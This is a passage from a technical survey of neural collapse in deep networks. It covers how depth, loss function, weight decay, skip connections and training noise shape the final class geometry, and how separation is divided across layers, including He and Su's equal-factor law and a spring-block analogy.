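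The equations also assume balanced layers. Small starting weights make this a reasonable approximation, but *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, concludes from its own examples that the bias towards low rank holds only when the starting weights are nearly balanced. The theorems also leave out activation functions in the head, although Garrod and colleagues saw a similar effect of depth in image classifiers with ReLU heads.

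The margin problem is even less relevant in practice because gradient flow approaches the problem's KKT points at a rate of only $1/\log t$, so halving the remaining distance requires squaring the training time. The arrangement with the lowest objective value may have no influence on a run of ordinary length if the early dynamics have already taken the network towards another stable solution.

The same slowness affects networks that are heading for collapse. In the example with 16 classes and $L=2$, raising the average strength from 1 to 2 roughly halves the remaining differences between modes. But this requires the margin to grow from 16 to 32, and because the margin grows only like $\log t$, that takes roughly $e^{16}$, or nine million, times as long. Without weight decay, any unevenness left once the network fits its labels confidently will therefore be practically unchanged when training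 stops.

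## Whether more layers sharpen or spoil the final geometry

Garrod and colleagues found that extra layers at the end of a network lower the rank of the final arrangement. Jacot and colleagues found that extra linear layers bring the class means closer to being perpendicular and equally long. Both groups tested their theory on a ResNet20 with added layers. Much of the apparent conflict comes from their different loss functions, since Garrod and colleagues used cross-entropy and Jacot and colleagues used squared error.

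### Balanced layers share the unevenness

In a balanced network that fits its labels closely, the class means are close to the columns of $W_L^+$, so NC2 and NC3 depend on the condition number $\kappa(W_L)$, which measures how unevenly $W_L$ scales different directions.

Let $P$ be the product of the $L_2$ linear layers. With two exactly balanced layers,

$$PP^\top = W_L\,(W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top)\,W_L^\top = W_L\,(W_L^\top W_L)\,W_L^\top = (W_LW_L^\top)^2 .$$

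The same substitution in a longer head gives $PP^\top = (W_LW_L^\top)^{L_2}$, and therefore

$$\kappa(W_L) = \kappa(P)^{1/L_2}.$$

The table shows what follows for the last matrix if the whole head scales its strongest direction 100 times as much as its weakest. The final column assumes an exact fit and uses Kantorovich's inequality, by which the cosine between a class mean and its classifier row is at least $2/(\kappa+1/\kappa)$.

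| Linear layers | $\kappa(W_L)$ | Lowest possible cosine between a class mean and its row of $W_L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.85 |

The head as a whole is as uneven as before. In the four-layer case, the condition number of the class means, counting only the part that affects the scores, is 100 at the head's input and falls to 32, 10 and 3.2 over the next three layers. The last features can look nearly collapsed while the features entering the head are far from it.

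Real layers are only approximately balanced, and the proof allows less imbalance as the linear head gets deeper. The proof's error term contains the factor $\tfrac12 L_2^2\, r^{2(L_2-1)}$, where $L_2$ is the number of linear layers and $r$ bounds the size of the weights and features. With $r=2$, going from two linear layers to eight multiplies this factor by about 65,000, so the layers must be that much better balanced for the same guarantee.

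### Weight cost limits the head's condition number

Depth helps only if $\kappa(P)$ does not grow too fast. If $\kappa(P)$ doubled with each added layer, $\kappa(W_L)$ would stay at 2. Jacot and colleagues give two conditions under which $\kappa(P)$ stays bounded however many linear layers there are.

One condition is that the network is close to a global minimum of squared error with weight decay. Suppose the nonlinear layers alone can output the correct one-hot labels, using weights of total squared size $c$. Each of the $L_2$ linear layers then only has to copy $K$ directions, which adds $K$ to the total squared size. The total is $c + KL_2$, and the weights at a global minimum that fits the labels can't have a larger total squared size than this.

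When the head is deep, a direction that the whole head scales by $s$ adds about $L_2 + 2\ln s$ to the squared weight norm. A large $s$ therefore uses up some of the extra budget $c$. A small $s$ slightly reduces the head's norm, but the nonlinear layers then need larger weights to produce larger features. Since $c$ does not depend on $L_2$, neither does the permitted condition number.

The resulting bound is loose. It contains the factor

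$$\exp\!\left(\frac{L_1K(\ln K-1)}{2L_2}\right),$$

where $L_1$ is the number of nonlinear layers. With ten classes and five nonlinear layers, it takes 47 linear layers to bring this factor alone down to 2. The theorem also assumes that weight decay is weak enough for a close fit to be worth its cost in weights. And it describes global minima, without showing that gradient descent reaches one.

### A large learning rate rules out sharp solutions

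The other condition concerns the learning rate. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac12 hx^2$, with curvature $h$. A gradient step multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta h$, so descent converges only if $h < 2/\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$, the curvature must be below 20. With a curvature of 15, each step halves the distance to the minimum, while with a curvature of 25, each step increases it by 50%.

When gradient descent trains a network with learning rate $\eta$, the largest curvature of the loss often rises until it is close to $2/\eta$ and then stays there. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Gradient descent can't settle at solutions with curvature much higher than this.

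For a network that fits its labels closely, the largest curvature is nearly the largest eigenvalue of the NTK on the training data. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the scores respond to changes in the weights, and each layer adds to it. A linear layer's contribution is at least proportional to $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number of the product from that layer to the output. The layers in this product must produce all $K$ labels, so if they pass one direction only weakly, the features entering them must be large in that direction. Large features make the scores sensitive to small weight changes, and the direction that the product passes most strongly amplifies the effect.

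If the learning rate is $\eta_0/L_2$, the total curvature can be at most about $2L_2/\eta_0$, or $2/\eta_0$ per linear layer on average. So for at least one layer in the first half of the head, the product of the weight matrices from that layer through the last must have a bounded condition number. Balancedness spreads the unevenness in this product's singular values over at least half of the head's layers, so $\kappa(W_L)$ approaches 1 as the head gets deeper.

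This argument cannot yet be combined with the training theorem for NC1, which requires far smaller steps in deep networks. Larger steps also leave more imbalance between layers, and the power law for $\kappa(W_L)$ requires that imbalance to be small.

### Deeper linear heads in practice

Jacot and colleagues trained two kinds of network with squared error and weight decay of 0.001 or 0.004. One was a fully connected network on MNIST, with five nonlinear layers followed by one to five linear layers. The other was a ResNet20 on CIFAR10, with one added nonlinear layer followed by one to six linear layers. In both, adding linear layers clearly improved the condition number of the last class means, but slightly worsened the condition number at the input to the first linear layer. NC1 did not depend strongly on the number of linear layers. These results fit the theory, although they varied considerably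 between runs, partly because the averages combine the two weight decay values.

They also followed NC2 through a single network and found that it improved at each linear layer. In the main text of the conference version, this network is a ResNet20 on CIFAR10, but in the figure's caption it is a nine-layer network on MNIST. The caption is probably wrong, because the MNIST network appears separately in the appendix, where its result is compared with the ResNet20's. NC2 improved at each linear layer in both networks.

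### Squared error needs every class direction

The one-hot label matrix has rank $K$. If the scores have rank $r$, the squared error is at least $(K-r)/K$ of the error of a network that outputs only zeros. Ten classes arranged on a circle give scores of rank two, so at least 80 per cent of that error remains, however large the weights are. Under cross-entropy, the same arrangement can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, because each correct score only has to exceed the others.

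A deep head could still save weight by using fewer directions, but under squared error this saving would ruin the fit.

In the deep UFM with linear layers and weight decay, whether collapse is optimal depends on the loss. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, note that earlier work had proved collapse optimal in this model under squared error. Garrod and Keating proved that it is generally not optimal under cross-entropy. With squared error and balanced classes, each direction has the same loss and the same penalty, so if one is worth keeping, all are.

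Both effects of depth can also occur in the same cross-entropy network. A deeper head may use fewer directions but scale the remaining ones more evenly in its last layer. The condition number excludes singular values that are exactly zero, so it would reflect only the more even scaling. Near rank deficiency in the scores is also easy to miss in a single layer. If two directions in the scores differ in strength by a factor of 10,000, they differ by only a factor of 10 in each of four balanced matrices.

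### A ReLU can restore lost rank

The squared-error argument applies to a linear head, which can't increase rank. Because a ReLU can increase rank, features may have low rank in the middle of a nonlinear network and full rank just before the classifier.

With two classes this makes no difference. In 2023, Súkeník and colleagues studied the deep UFM with ReLUs, squared error and weight decay, and proved that for two classes every optimal solution is collapsed, provided that

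$$n\,\lambda_{H}\lambda_{1}\cdots\lambda_{L} < \frac{(L-1)^{L-1}}{2^{L+1}L^{2L}} .$$

Here $\lambda_H$ is the penalty on the features and $\lambda_\ell$ the penalty on matrix $\ell$. If the product exceeds the threshold, the best solution sets every weight to zero. For three matrices, 50 examples per class and equal penalties, collapse is optimal up to a penalty of about 0.051. With two classes, each layer's features have only two singular values, and the problem splits into two identical problems, one for each value. The solution is unique, so the singular values are equal and the class means are perpendicular.

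With more classes, the result reverses. Súkeník and colleagues (2024) constructed a solution with lower loss than any collapsed one for at least three matrices and ten classes, or at least four matrices and six classes. Their experiments suggest that with four matrices, collapse is already suboptimal at three classes.

For ten classes, the construction takes five points, which form ten pairs, and assigns each class a different pair. In the intermediate layers, each class mean has equal positive entries for its two points and zeros elsewhere. The features therefore have rank 5. They have no negative entries, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.

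The last hidden layer has a neuron for each pair. It gives weight −1 to the two points in its own pair and +1 to the other three. Up to a common factor, its input is then:

- −2 for the class with the same pair
- 0 for a class that shares one point with it
- +2 for a class that shares none

These inputs form a 10 × 10 matrix that still has rank 5. The ReLU changes only the −2s, to zeros, which raises the rank to 10. The classifier can then fit the one-hot labels exactly, even though all the earlier layers needed to represent only five directions.

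Gradient descent can find such solutions. Súkeník and colleagues trained the model with four matrices, ten classes and a width of 30. The intermediate layers ended with ranks between 5 and 8, and a few runs reproduced the construction exactly. Within-class spread still vanished, which they proved happens in the last layer of any optimal solution. But the final class means were not perpendicular, so low rank in earlier layers can also affect NC2 in the last layer.

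Jacot and colleagues saw related behaviour in ordinary fully connected networks, where the layers became better balanced as the number of nonlinear layers rose from 4 to 12, and the ReLUs in some layers had less effect. The last nonlinear layers still relied heavily on their ReLUs to fit the data. A deep ReLU network may therefore behave much like a linear one through most of its layers, and so face similar pressure towards low rank.

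### Four heads on the same backbone

All four groups of experiments in the table added fully connected layers to a ResNet20 and trained it on CIFAR10.

| Experiment | Added layers | Loss | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues | 1 nonlinear, then 1 to 6 linear | Squared error | 0.001 or 0.004 | More even class means with more linear layers |
| Súkeník and colleagues | 5, with ReLUs | Squared error | 0.08 | Rank 8 or 9 in the third added layer |
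| Garrod and Keating | 3 linear | Cross-entropy | 0.005 on the added layers, $10^{-6}$ on the features | Three singular values above $10^{-6}$ |
| Garrod and colleagues | 1 to 8, with ReLUs | Cross-entropy | None | Lower effective rank of the scores with more layers |

The two experiments with purely linear final layers best test the effect of the loss. Squared error led to nearly perpendicular class means, while cross-entropy led to a rank of 3. Garrod and Keating also applied weight decay differently, penalizing the features directly instead of the backbone's weights. But they still found low rank on CIFAR10 when they penalized every weight in the network, so the placement of the penalty is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference.

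The ReLU head trained with squared error lost less rank, and only under strong weight decay. On MNIST, with a weight decay of 0.04, Súkeník and colleagues found ranks of 5 to 7 in the third added layer. Rank was lowest in the middle of the head. On CIFAR10, the effective ranks of the five layers were 8.96, 7.46, 6.88, 7.04 and 7.73, so rank partly recovered in the last two layers.

Garrod and colleagues used no weight decay, so their result supports the claim that depth alone can lower rank in a real network. They trained for 5,000 epochs on CIFAR10 and 4,000 on MNIST, with very large batches to approximate full gradient descent. With one added layer, the effective rank was about 9, as in full collapse. The rank fell as they added layers, more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR10. Widening a three-layer head from 50 to 200 neurons generally raised the rank again.

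Among the 45 MNIST networks, those with lower effective rank tended to perform worse on the test set. This suggests that the lost directions matter, but the networks also differed in depth and width, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of geometry.

### Why training often reaches collapse anyway

Collapse is common in experiments even where these theorems show that a better solution exists. Garrod and Keating partly explain this by showing that collapse is a local optimum of the margin problem without weight decay. Similarly, in their cross-entropy model with weak weight decay, some collapsed solutions have no direction of negative curvature, so gradient descent can settle at them.

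Weak weight decay also reduces the difference in loss between solutions. As the penalty approaches zero, every arrangement that classifies the data correctly can grow until its loss is nearly zero, so collapse becomes almost as good as the best low-rank solution. Garrod and Keating considered whether gradient descent might favor collapse because its minima are flatter. They found that the curvatures of both kinds of solution go to zero and their ratio approaches a constant, so flatness alone does not explain the preference.

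Width has a clearer effect. In the deep UFM with squared error, Súkeník and colleagues found that wide models almost always collapsed, while narrow ones usually found low-rank solutions with lower loss. The wide models could also represent those solutions, but training did not find them. Garrod and colleagues explain the effect of width under cross-entropy by showing that wide random matrices start the scores close to a simplex. The same mechanism could operate with squared error.

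The effect of the learning rate is less clear. Súkeník and colleagues found that larger learning rates led to lower ranks in the deep UFM, but they found no clear relation in full networks with ordinary weight decay. The stability argument of Jacot and colleagues links larger learning rates to better-conditioned linear heads. This need not conflict with the deep UFM result, because a bounded condition number in a linear head does not constrain the rank before the last ReLU.

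### Skip connections make copying free

A plain layer needs nonzero weights to pass a direction on unchanged, but a residual layer computes $x + f(x)$, so it copies its input when all its weights are zero. The connection that carries $x$ past the layer is called a skip connection.

For example, suppose a chain of layers with one weight each has to multiply its input by $e^2\approx 7.4$. In a plain chain of 10 layers, each weight is $e^{0.2}$ and the squared weights sum to 14.9. With 100 layers, the sum rises to 104. In a residual chain, a layer with weight $x$ multiplies its input by $1+x$, and the sum of squared weights falls from 0.49 with 10 layers to 0.04 with 100.

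Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, used this fact to prove that collapse is approximately optimal in very deep residual networks. Their networks have a single linear classifier and layer normalisation, which fixes the length of each feature vector. As depth grows, the total regularisation penalty for moving the training examples to any arrangement goes to zero, so the features become effectively unconstrained. The problem reduces to a UFM, whose optimum is collapsed under both cross-entropy and squared error. The distance from full collapse shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of blocks, so a tenfold improvement takes about a hundred times as many blocks.

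This version of the theorem covers blocks with one weight matrix, but standard residual blocks and the feedforward parts of transformers usually have two. With two matrices, each layer in the example multiplies by $1+x^2$, and the squared weights sum to about 4 however deep the chain is. For two-matrix blocks, the proof works only if weight decay shrinks with depth in every layer except the last. Súkeník and colleagues also give a dataset on which the optimum does not approach collapse if weight decay stays constant. The theorem therefore does not show that collapse is optimal in standard ResNets and transformers with constant weight decay.

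The proof builds a network that moves one training example at a time, with a separate group of blocks for each, and there is no reason to expect gradient descent to produce such a network. But Súkeník and colleagues also trained ResNets and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks, using cross-entropy loss, on MNIST, CIFAR10 and film reviews. All three collapse measures generally improved with depth, as predicted. For the film reviews, they reported only the runs that converged, because training was unstable.

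The extra layers in these networks are in the residual part, before a single classifier matrix, whereas Garrod and colleagues added plain layers after the residual part. The two results are therefore compatible, even though depth had opposite effects under the same loss.

### Do skip connections explain why collapse is so common?

Garrod and colleagues suggest that skip connections might help deep networks reach neural collapse. Most of the networks in the 2020 measurements had skip connections, and VGG, which has none, converged to collapse most weakly. A plausible reason is that discarding directions reduces a residual network's regularization penalty little or not at all.

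The ResNet20 experiments are consistent with this explanation. Their backbones had skip connections, but the added layers, where low rank appeared, did not. Skip connections earlier in a network evidently do not prevent low rank in later layers that lack them.

Skip connections are not necessary for collapse. The fully connected networks of Jacot and colleagues collapsed on MNIST without them under squared error, and VGG, which also lacks them, moved towards collapse under cross-entropy. Large width and weak weight decay may be enough for a plain network to collapse even when a low-rank solution would be better. Skip connections could then explain why collapse is close to optimal in many residual networks, but not every case in which training reaches it. The comparison with VGG can't isolate their effect, because the architectures differ in other ways too. A more direct test would add skip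 connections to the ReLU heads that Garrod and colleagues used and check whether the effective rank still falls with depth.

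## How separation is divided among layers after training

Two networks can finish training with equally collapsed last-layer features but differ greatly in how much each layer contributes to separating the classes. Every layer may separate them a little further, or nearly all the separation may happen in the last few layers. He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found that each layer improves separation by the same factor in many trained networks. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *A spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, treat this even division as a special case that occurs when training noise offsets the effect of the activation functions.

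### A constant factor per layer

He and Su measured the separation fuzziness of each layer,

$$D_\ell = \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

which is the 2020 formula for NC1 without the division by $K$. $D_0$ describes the raw inputs, and $D_\ell$ describes the features after layer $\ell$. In trained networks they found

$$D_\ell \approx \rho^{\,\ell} D_0, \qquad 0<\rho<1 .$$

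Each layer then lowers $\log D$ by the same amount, so a plot of $\log D_\ell$ against $\ell$ is a straight line.

In their main experiments, He and Su used fully connected ReLU networks with 4, 8 or 20 layers and 100 neurons in each hidden layer. They trained each network for 600 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, using SGD, SGD with momentum, or Adam. Across the nine networks, the correlation between the layer number and $\log D_\ell$ ranged from −0.997 to −1.000, where −1 means an exact straight line.

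For the 20-layer network trained with Adam, $\rho$ was 0.818. The number of layers needed to halve the fuzziness is therefore

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/0.818)} \approx 3.45 .$$

Each hidden layer reduces the fuzziness by the same factor, so later layers remove less of it. The first layer removes 18 per cent of the original fuzziness and the nineteenth removes 0.5 per cent. After all 19 hidden layers, about 2.2 per cent of the original remains.

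He and Su found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and with classes of unequal size. It also held for each class separately, though with more noise, and held only approximately on test images. They also froze the first ten layers of a trained 20-layer network and trained five new layers on top. The new layers again reduced fuzziness by a roughly constant factor, so an even division can arise within one part of a network.

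The layers can divide separation evenly before collapse is complete. In a 20-layer network, the correlation had reached −0.996 by epoch 100, but the last layer's fuzziness did not settle until after epoch 400. Before the division becomes even, earlier layers reach their final share sooner than later ones.

### How much unevenness a high correlation allows

A correlation close to −1 is only weak evidence that layers contribute equally, because any steadily falling curve correlates fairly strongly with a straight line. Suppose four layers lower $\log D$ by amounts in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. The last layer lowers it seven times as much as the first, yet the correlation is still −0.96. In a 20-layer network, even with a correlation of −0.997, the last hidden layer could contribute roughly 1.7 times as much as the first if the contributions rise steadily in between.

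He and Su also selected the learning rate for its fit to the law. They trained each network at seven learning rates, or five for Adam, and kept the one whose final epoch came closest to a straight line. The nine correlations therefore show that some learning rate divides separation almost evenly among the layers at each network depth, but not that a typical one does. Selection doesn't fully explain the pattern, because a separate test with nine layers also showed it at learning rates of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1.

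The training sets were small, with 1,000 images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. The pattern persisted with images of 32 × 32 pixels and with up to 5,000 examples, although larger training sets could need more layers to halve the fuzziness. The pattern was often unclear without batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's outputs to a standard mean and variance within each batch. Deep networks were also hard to train without it.

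### The best depth, and the case for an even division

The final fuzziness is $\rho^{L-1}D_0$, so adding layers would always improve separation if $\rho$ were the same for networks of every depth. In practice, $\rho$ is larger in deeper networks, and He and Su's 20-layer networks ended with more fuzziness on Fashion-MNIST than their 8-layer ones. An 8-layer network can match the 20-layer network's total reduction if each layer multiplies fuzziness by 0.58, and a smaller factor would give it better separation.

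Final fuzziness was lowest at a depth of 6 for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10. This depth increased with the difficulty of the dataset. These values apply to fully connected networks trained on 1,000 small images and are not a guide to the best depth for other architectures. Networks with 20 neurons per layer separated the classes poorly, but He and Su expected extra neurons to add little beyond a certain width.

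He and Su give a mathematical argument that an even division makes separation more robust. Let $r_\ell = D_\ell/D_{\ell-1}$ be the factor for layer $\ell$, and $R$ the product of all the factors. If a disturbance to the weights changes every $r_\ell$ by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, then $R$ changes by about

$$\varepsilon R\sum_\ell \frac{1}{r_\ell}.$$

For a fixed $R$, the disturbance changes $R$ least when all the factors are equal. For example, three layers with factors of 0.1 each have $R=0.001$, and the disturbance changes it by $0.03\varepsilon$. Factors of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01 give the same $R$, but the disturbance changes it by $0.107\varepsilon$.

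The conclusion depends on the disturbance changing every layer by the same amount, which He and Su acknowledge is unlikely. If the disturbance instead changed every factor by the same percentage, the effect on $R$ would not depend on how separation is divided among the layers.

He and Su also compared two 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10. They trained one in the ordinary way. For the other, they trained the first ten layers with the last ten frozen, then the last ten with the first ten frozen. Both networks classified every training image correctly, with almost the same loss. The ordinary network had a correlation of −0.997 and a test accuracy of 23.85 per cent, while the other had a correlation of −0.971 and a test accuracy of 19.67 per cent. This is consistent with even division improving test accuracy, but training in two halves could also lower accuracy for other reasons. He and Su note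 that some networks with good test performance don't follow the law, though further tuning could restore it with about the same accuracy or better.

### Why balanced linear layers contribute equally

He and Su left the cause of the pattern open. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) derived a similar law for deep linear networks trained with squared error, using the trace ratio $C_\ell = \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_W/\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_B$ instead of separation fuzziness.

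The simplest case has $n$ examples per class, and all inputs have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The argument relies on three properties of the trained weights:

- The product of all the weight matrices is the smallest one that fits the labels. It has $K$ singular values of $\sqrt n$ and maps all differences within a class to zero.
- The layers are balanced, so each of the $L$ matrices contributes an equal share, $n^{1/(2L)}$, to each of those $K$ singular values.
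- Nearly all other singular values stay at their small starting size $\varepsilon$, because gradient descent changes each matrix in only $2K$ directions.

The class means lie in the $K$ strong directions, and the differences within classes lie almost entirely in the weak ones. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance between classes by about $n^{1/L}$ and the variance within classes by about $\varepsilon^2$, so that

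$$\frac{C_{\ell+1}}{C_\ell} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{n^{1/L}} .$$

The factor is the same for every hidden layer because the hidden layers all have the same singular values. An earlier proof in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) relies on the same fact.

With ten examples per class, six layers and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the factor is $0.09/1.47\approx0.061$, so each layer reduces $C$ to about a sixteenth of its previous value. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the factor is 0.17, or about a sixth. In this model, training strengthens the directions that distinguish classes, and the remaining weights stay small because they started small, so the layers compress each class without having to learn to do so. Weight decay would shrink those remaining weights further and lower the factor in every layer.

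### How far the linear explanation reaches

The full theorem allows inputs that are only nearly perpendicular, but it requires at least as many input dimensions as training examples. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet this condition, because it has 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images. Wang and colleagues also proved that training produces the required weights, but only for exactly perpendicular inputs with as many dimensions as examples. That proof assumes gradient flow, initial weight matrices that scale all directions equally, and convergence to a global optimum.

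$C$ can fall by an almost constant factor per layer even when a network is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Wang and colleagues trained six-layer linear networks on 30 synthetic examples in three classes, with starting scales of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. This happened at all three scales, and $C$ stayed close to the theorem's upper and lower bounds. For a network of width 50 with a starting scale of 0.3, however, the imbalance between the last two layers is about 0.62, while the theorem requires it to be at most about 0.0015.

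The theorem gives a weaker result for the angles between classes than for within-class compression, which it bounds from both above and below. For the angles, it gives only a lower bound on how far apart the two closest class means are in direction. This bound rises linearly with the layer number, but for the last features it is positive only if $\theta+4\delta$ is below 1/32, where $\theta$ measures how far the inputs are from perpendicular and $\delta$ measures the imbalance. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular, the class means are already perpendicular before the first layer.

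To relate the theory to ordinary networks, Wang and colleagues compared two eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with ReLUs throughout and one with three ReLU layers followed by five linear layers. In both, a linear classifier fitted to the features of the first few layers classified nearly all training images correctly. The effective dimension of the features rose in those first layers and then fell. $C$ decreased through the later layers of both networks, more smoothly in the one with linear layers. Linear layers can therefore act much like the later ReLU layers once nonlinear layers have made the classes separable.

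This explanation does not fully account for the law that He and Su measured. They point out that a linear transformation leaves separation fuzziness roughly unchanged, and they consider nonlinearity essential to the law. For the six points used earlier to compare NC1 formulas, a linear layer that halves every vertical coordinate lowers the ratio of traces from 0.67 to 0.29, but the fuzziness stays at 0.17 because vertical spread does not affect it in this example.

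The problem is most obvious in the theory's simplest case, where the inputs are exactly perpendicular. The differences within classes are then perpendicular to the differences between class means, so separation fuzziness is zero before the first layer. Wang and colleagues' theorem therefore explains an equal-factor law for the ratio of traces, but not why ReLU networks follow the law for separation fuzziness.

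### A chain of blocks and springs

Shi, Pan and Dokmanić asked what makes the division uneven. They trained networks with different amounts of nonlinearity and noise, and recorded where in each network the separation took place. One can vary nonlinearity gradually by changing a leaky ReLU's slope for negative inputs from 1, where the function is linear, to 0, where it is an ordinary ReLU.

The results form a phase diagram with nonlinearity on one axis and noise on the other. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the later layers contribute most to class separation. Adding noise increases the earlier layers' share until all layers contribute equally. With still more noise, the earlier layers contribute more than the later ones.

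To explain the diagram, Shi and colleagues compare a network to a row of blocks on a rough surface, joined by springs. The left end of the chain is fixed, and training pulls the right end to a given distance. Each spring corresponds to a layer, and its extension $d_\ell$ to the amount by which that layer lowers the logarithm of within-class spread relative to between-class spread. If $x_\ell$ is the position of block $\ell$, then $d_\ell = x_\ell - x_{\ell-1}$. Without inertia, the block moves according to

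$$\gamma\frac{dx_\ell}{dt} = k\,(x_{\ell+1}-2x_\ell+x_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell + \text{noise},$$

where $\gamma$ is a damping constant, $k$ is the stiffness of the springs, and $f_\ell$ is the friction on the block. The bracket equals $d_{\ell+1}-d_\ell$, so a block moves forward when the spring ahead of it is sufficiently more extended than the spring behind it.

Take three blocks, four springs and a total extension of 8. Without friction, the blocks move until all the springs are equally extended, at 2 each. With friction of strength $\mu$ and a slow, steady pull, each block stops as soon as

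$$k\,(d_{\ell+1}-d_\ell) = \mu .$$

If $\mu/k=1$, each spring extends by 1 more than the one before it, so the four extensions are $d$, $d+1$, $d+2$ and $d+3$. They must sum to 8, so $d=0.5$. The extensions are therefore 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the last layer contributes seven times as much separation as the first.

The division also depends on the total extension. If it were only 3, the same friction would give extensions of 0, 0, 1 and 2. The pull would never reach the first block, so the first two layers would contribute no separation.

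Shaking the chain helps the blocks overcome friction. If friction is equally strong in both directions, strong shaking only makes the average extensions equal again. It can stretch the earlier springs beyond that point only if friction resists backward movement more than forward movement. Under very strong shaking, the average friction on a block approaches half the difference between the forward and backward strengths. With a forward strength of 1 and a backward strength of 3, both relative to $k$, the average friction approaches −1, which reverses the original division.

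| Condition | Spring 1 | Spring 2 | Spring 3 | Spring 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forward friction 1, slow pull | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Forward friction 1, backward friction 3, very strong shaking | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The University of Basel's *What a folding ruler can tell us about neural networks* uses a folding ruler to illustrate how separation is divided among layers. Pulling one end slowly mainly opens the sections near the hand, while shaking the ruler during the pull opens the sections more evenly.

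### Which parts of the chain are measurements

Only some parts of the chain correspond to quantities that one can measure or set in a network.

| Part of the chain | Counterpart in a network | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of a spring | Fall in log spread ratio across one layer | Measurement |
| Total extension | Fall across the whole network | Measurement |
| Pull on the right end | Pressure from the loss to fit the labels | Analogy |
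| Stiffness of the springs | Tendency of layers to share the work | Analogy, with a basis in linear networks |
| Friction | Nonlinearity of the activation functions | Experimenters set the nonlinearity; its conversion into friction is an analogy |
| Shaking | Randomness from training | Experimenters set its sources; their conversion into one noise strength is an analogy |

Deep linear networks support the analogy in one respect. They have no activation functions, which corresponds to no friction, and Wang and colleagues found that each hidden layer contributes an equal share of the separation, as in the first row of the spring table. For nonlinear networks, one plausible reason for the friction is that activation functions distort the gradient on its way back from the loss, so less of the pull reaches the earlier layers.

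Shi and colleagues chose the chain as a simple mechanical system and showed that it reproduces the same phase diagram. They did not derive it from the equations of gradient descent. Shi calls the agreement between such systems and real networks "almost uncanny". This agreement is good evidence that the opposing effects of nonlinearity and noise are real, but it doesn't show that the weights obey an equation like the one for the blocks. It also doesn't provide a way to calculate $\mu$ from an activation function before training.

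### Learning rate, batch size and dropout

Small batches, high learning rates and dropout all add noise to training, which corresponds to shaking in this analogy. The variance of SGD's gradient estimate is roughly proportional to $1/B$ for batches of $B$ examples. A higher learning rate makes each gradient error change the weights more. Dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons to zero at each step. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, more noise from any of these sources shifted separation towards earlier layers.

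He and Su's selection of learning rates may therefore matter to their result. If the learning rate controls how separation is divided among the layers, then choosing the rate that gives the straightest line amounts to choosing the noise level at which the two effects cancel. A rate too low for a given network would leave most of the separation to the later layers, and one too high would shift it to the earlier layers.

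It also suggests caution in applying theories based on gradient flow, which has no noise. In a nonlinear network, gradient flow should divide separation among the layers most unevenly, with most of it occurring in the later layers. A linear head has no nonlinearity for noise to offset, so its layers should still share separation evenly without noise.

Shi and colleagues also found that networks with an even division tended to generalise best. In the chain, the elastic energy $\tfrac k2\sum d_\ell^2$ for a given total extension is lowest when the extensions are equal. It is $8k$ for the even chain and $10.5k$ for the uneven one. The energy summarises unevenness in a single number, but a low energy is not itself a reason for better predictions on new data. Moderate dropout and smaller batches can also improve test accuracy in other ways, so the same training noise might produce both an even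 division and high accuracy without one causing the other.

### Larger networks divide the work less evenly

Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Are all layers created equal*, tested the law on larger image classifiers, namely ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and Swin Transformers, which adapt the transformer architecture to images. For every pair of classes, they divided the average within-class variance by the squared distance between the class means, then summed the results. This measure avoids the pseudo-inverse and, like the ratio of traces, includes spread in every direction.

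Later layers generally improved separation faster than earlier ones, in both architectures and on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, each layer improved separation by a nearly constant factor. In ResNets with 50 or more layers on the two CIFAR datasets, separation improved in the early layers, hardly changed in the middle, and improved again towards the end. Making these networks deeper mostly lengthened the middle stretch.

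The extra depth also added little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 94.72 per cent with 18 layers, 95.55 with 50, and 95.58 with either 101 or 152. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 74.52 per cent with 18 layers to 75.91 with 50 and 76.01 with 152. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the flat part explains why researchers can remove middle layers from some large models with little loss in performance.

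The deeper ResNets divided separation less evenly than ResNet18 but were slightly more accurate, which suggests that good accuracy does not generally require even division. These results are also difficult to reproduce with the simplest spring chain, in which all springs and blocks are alike, because its extensions can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay equal from one end to the other. Small extensions in the middle with larger ones at both ends require friction, stiffness or noise that varies between layers.

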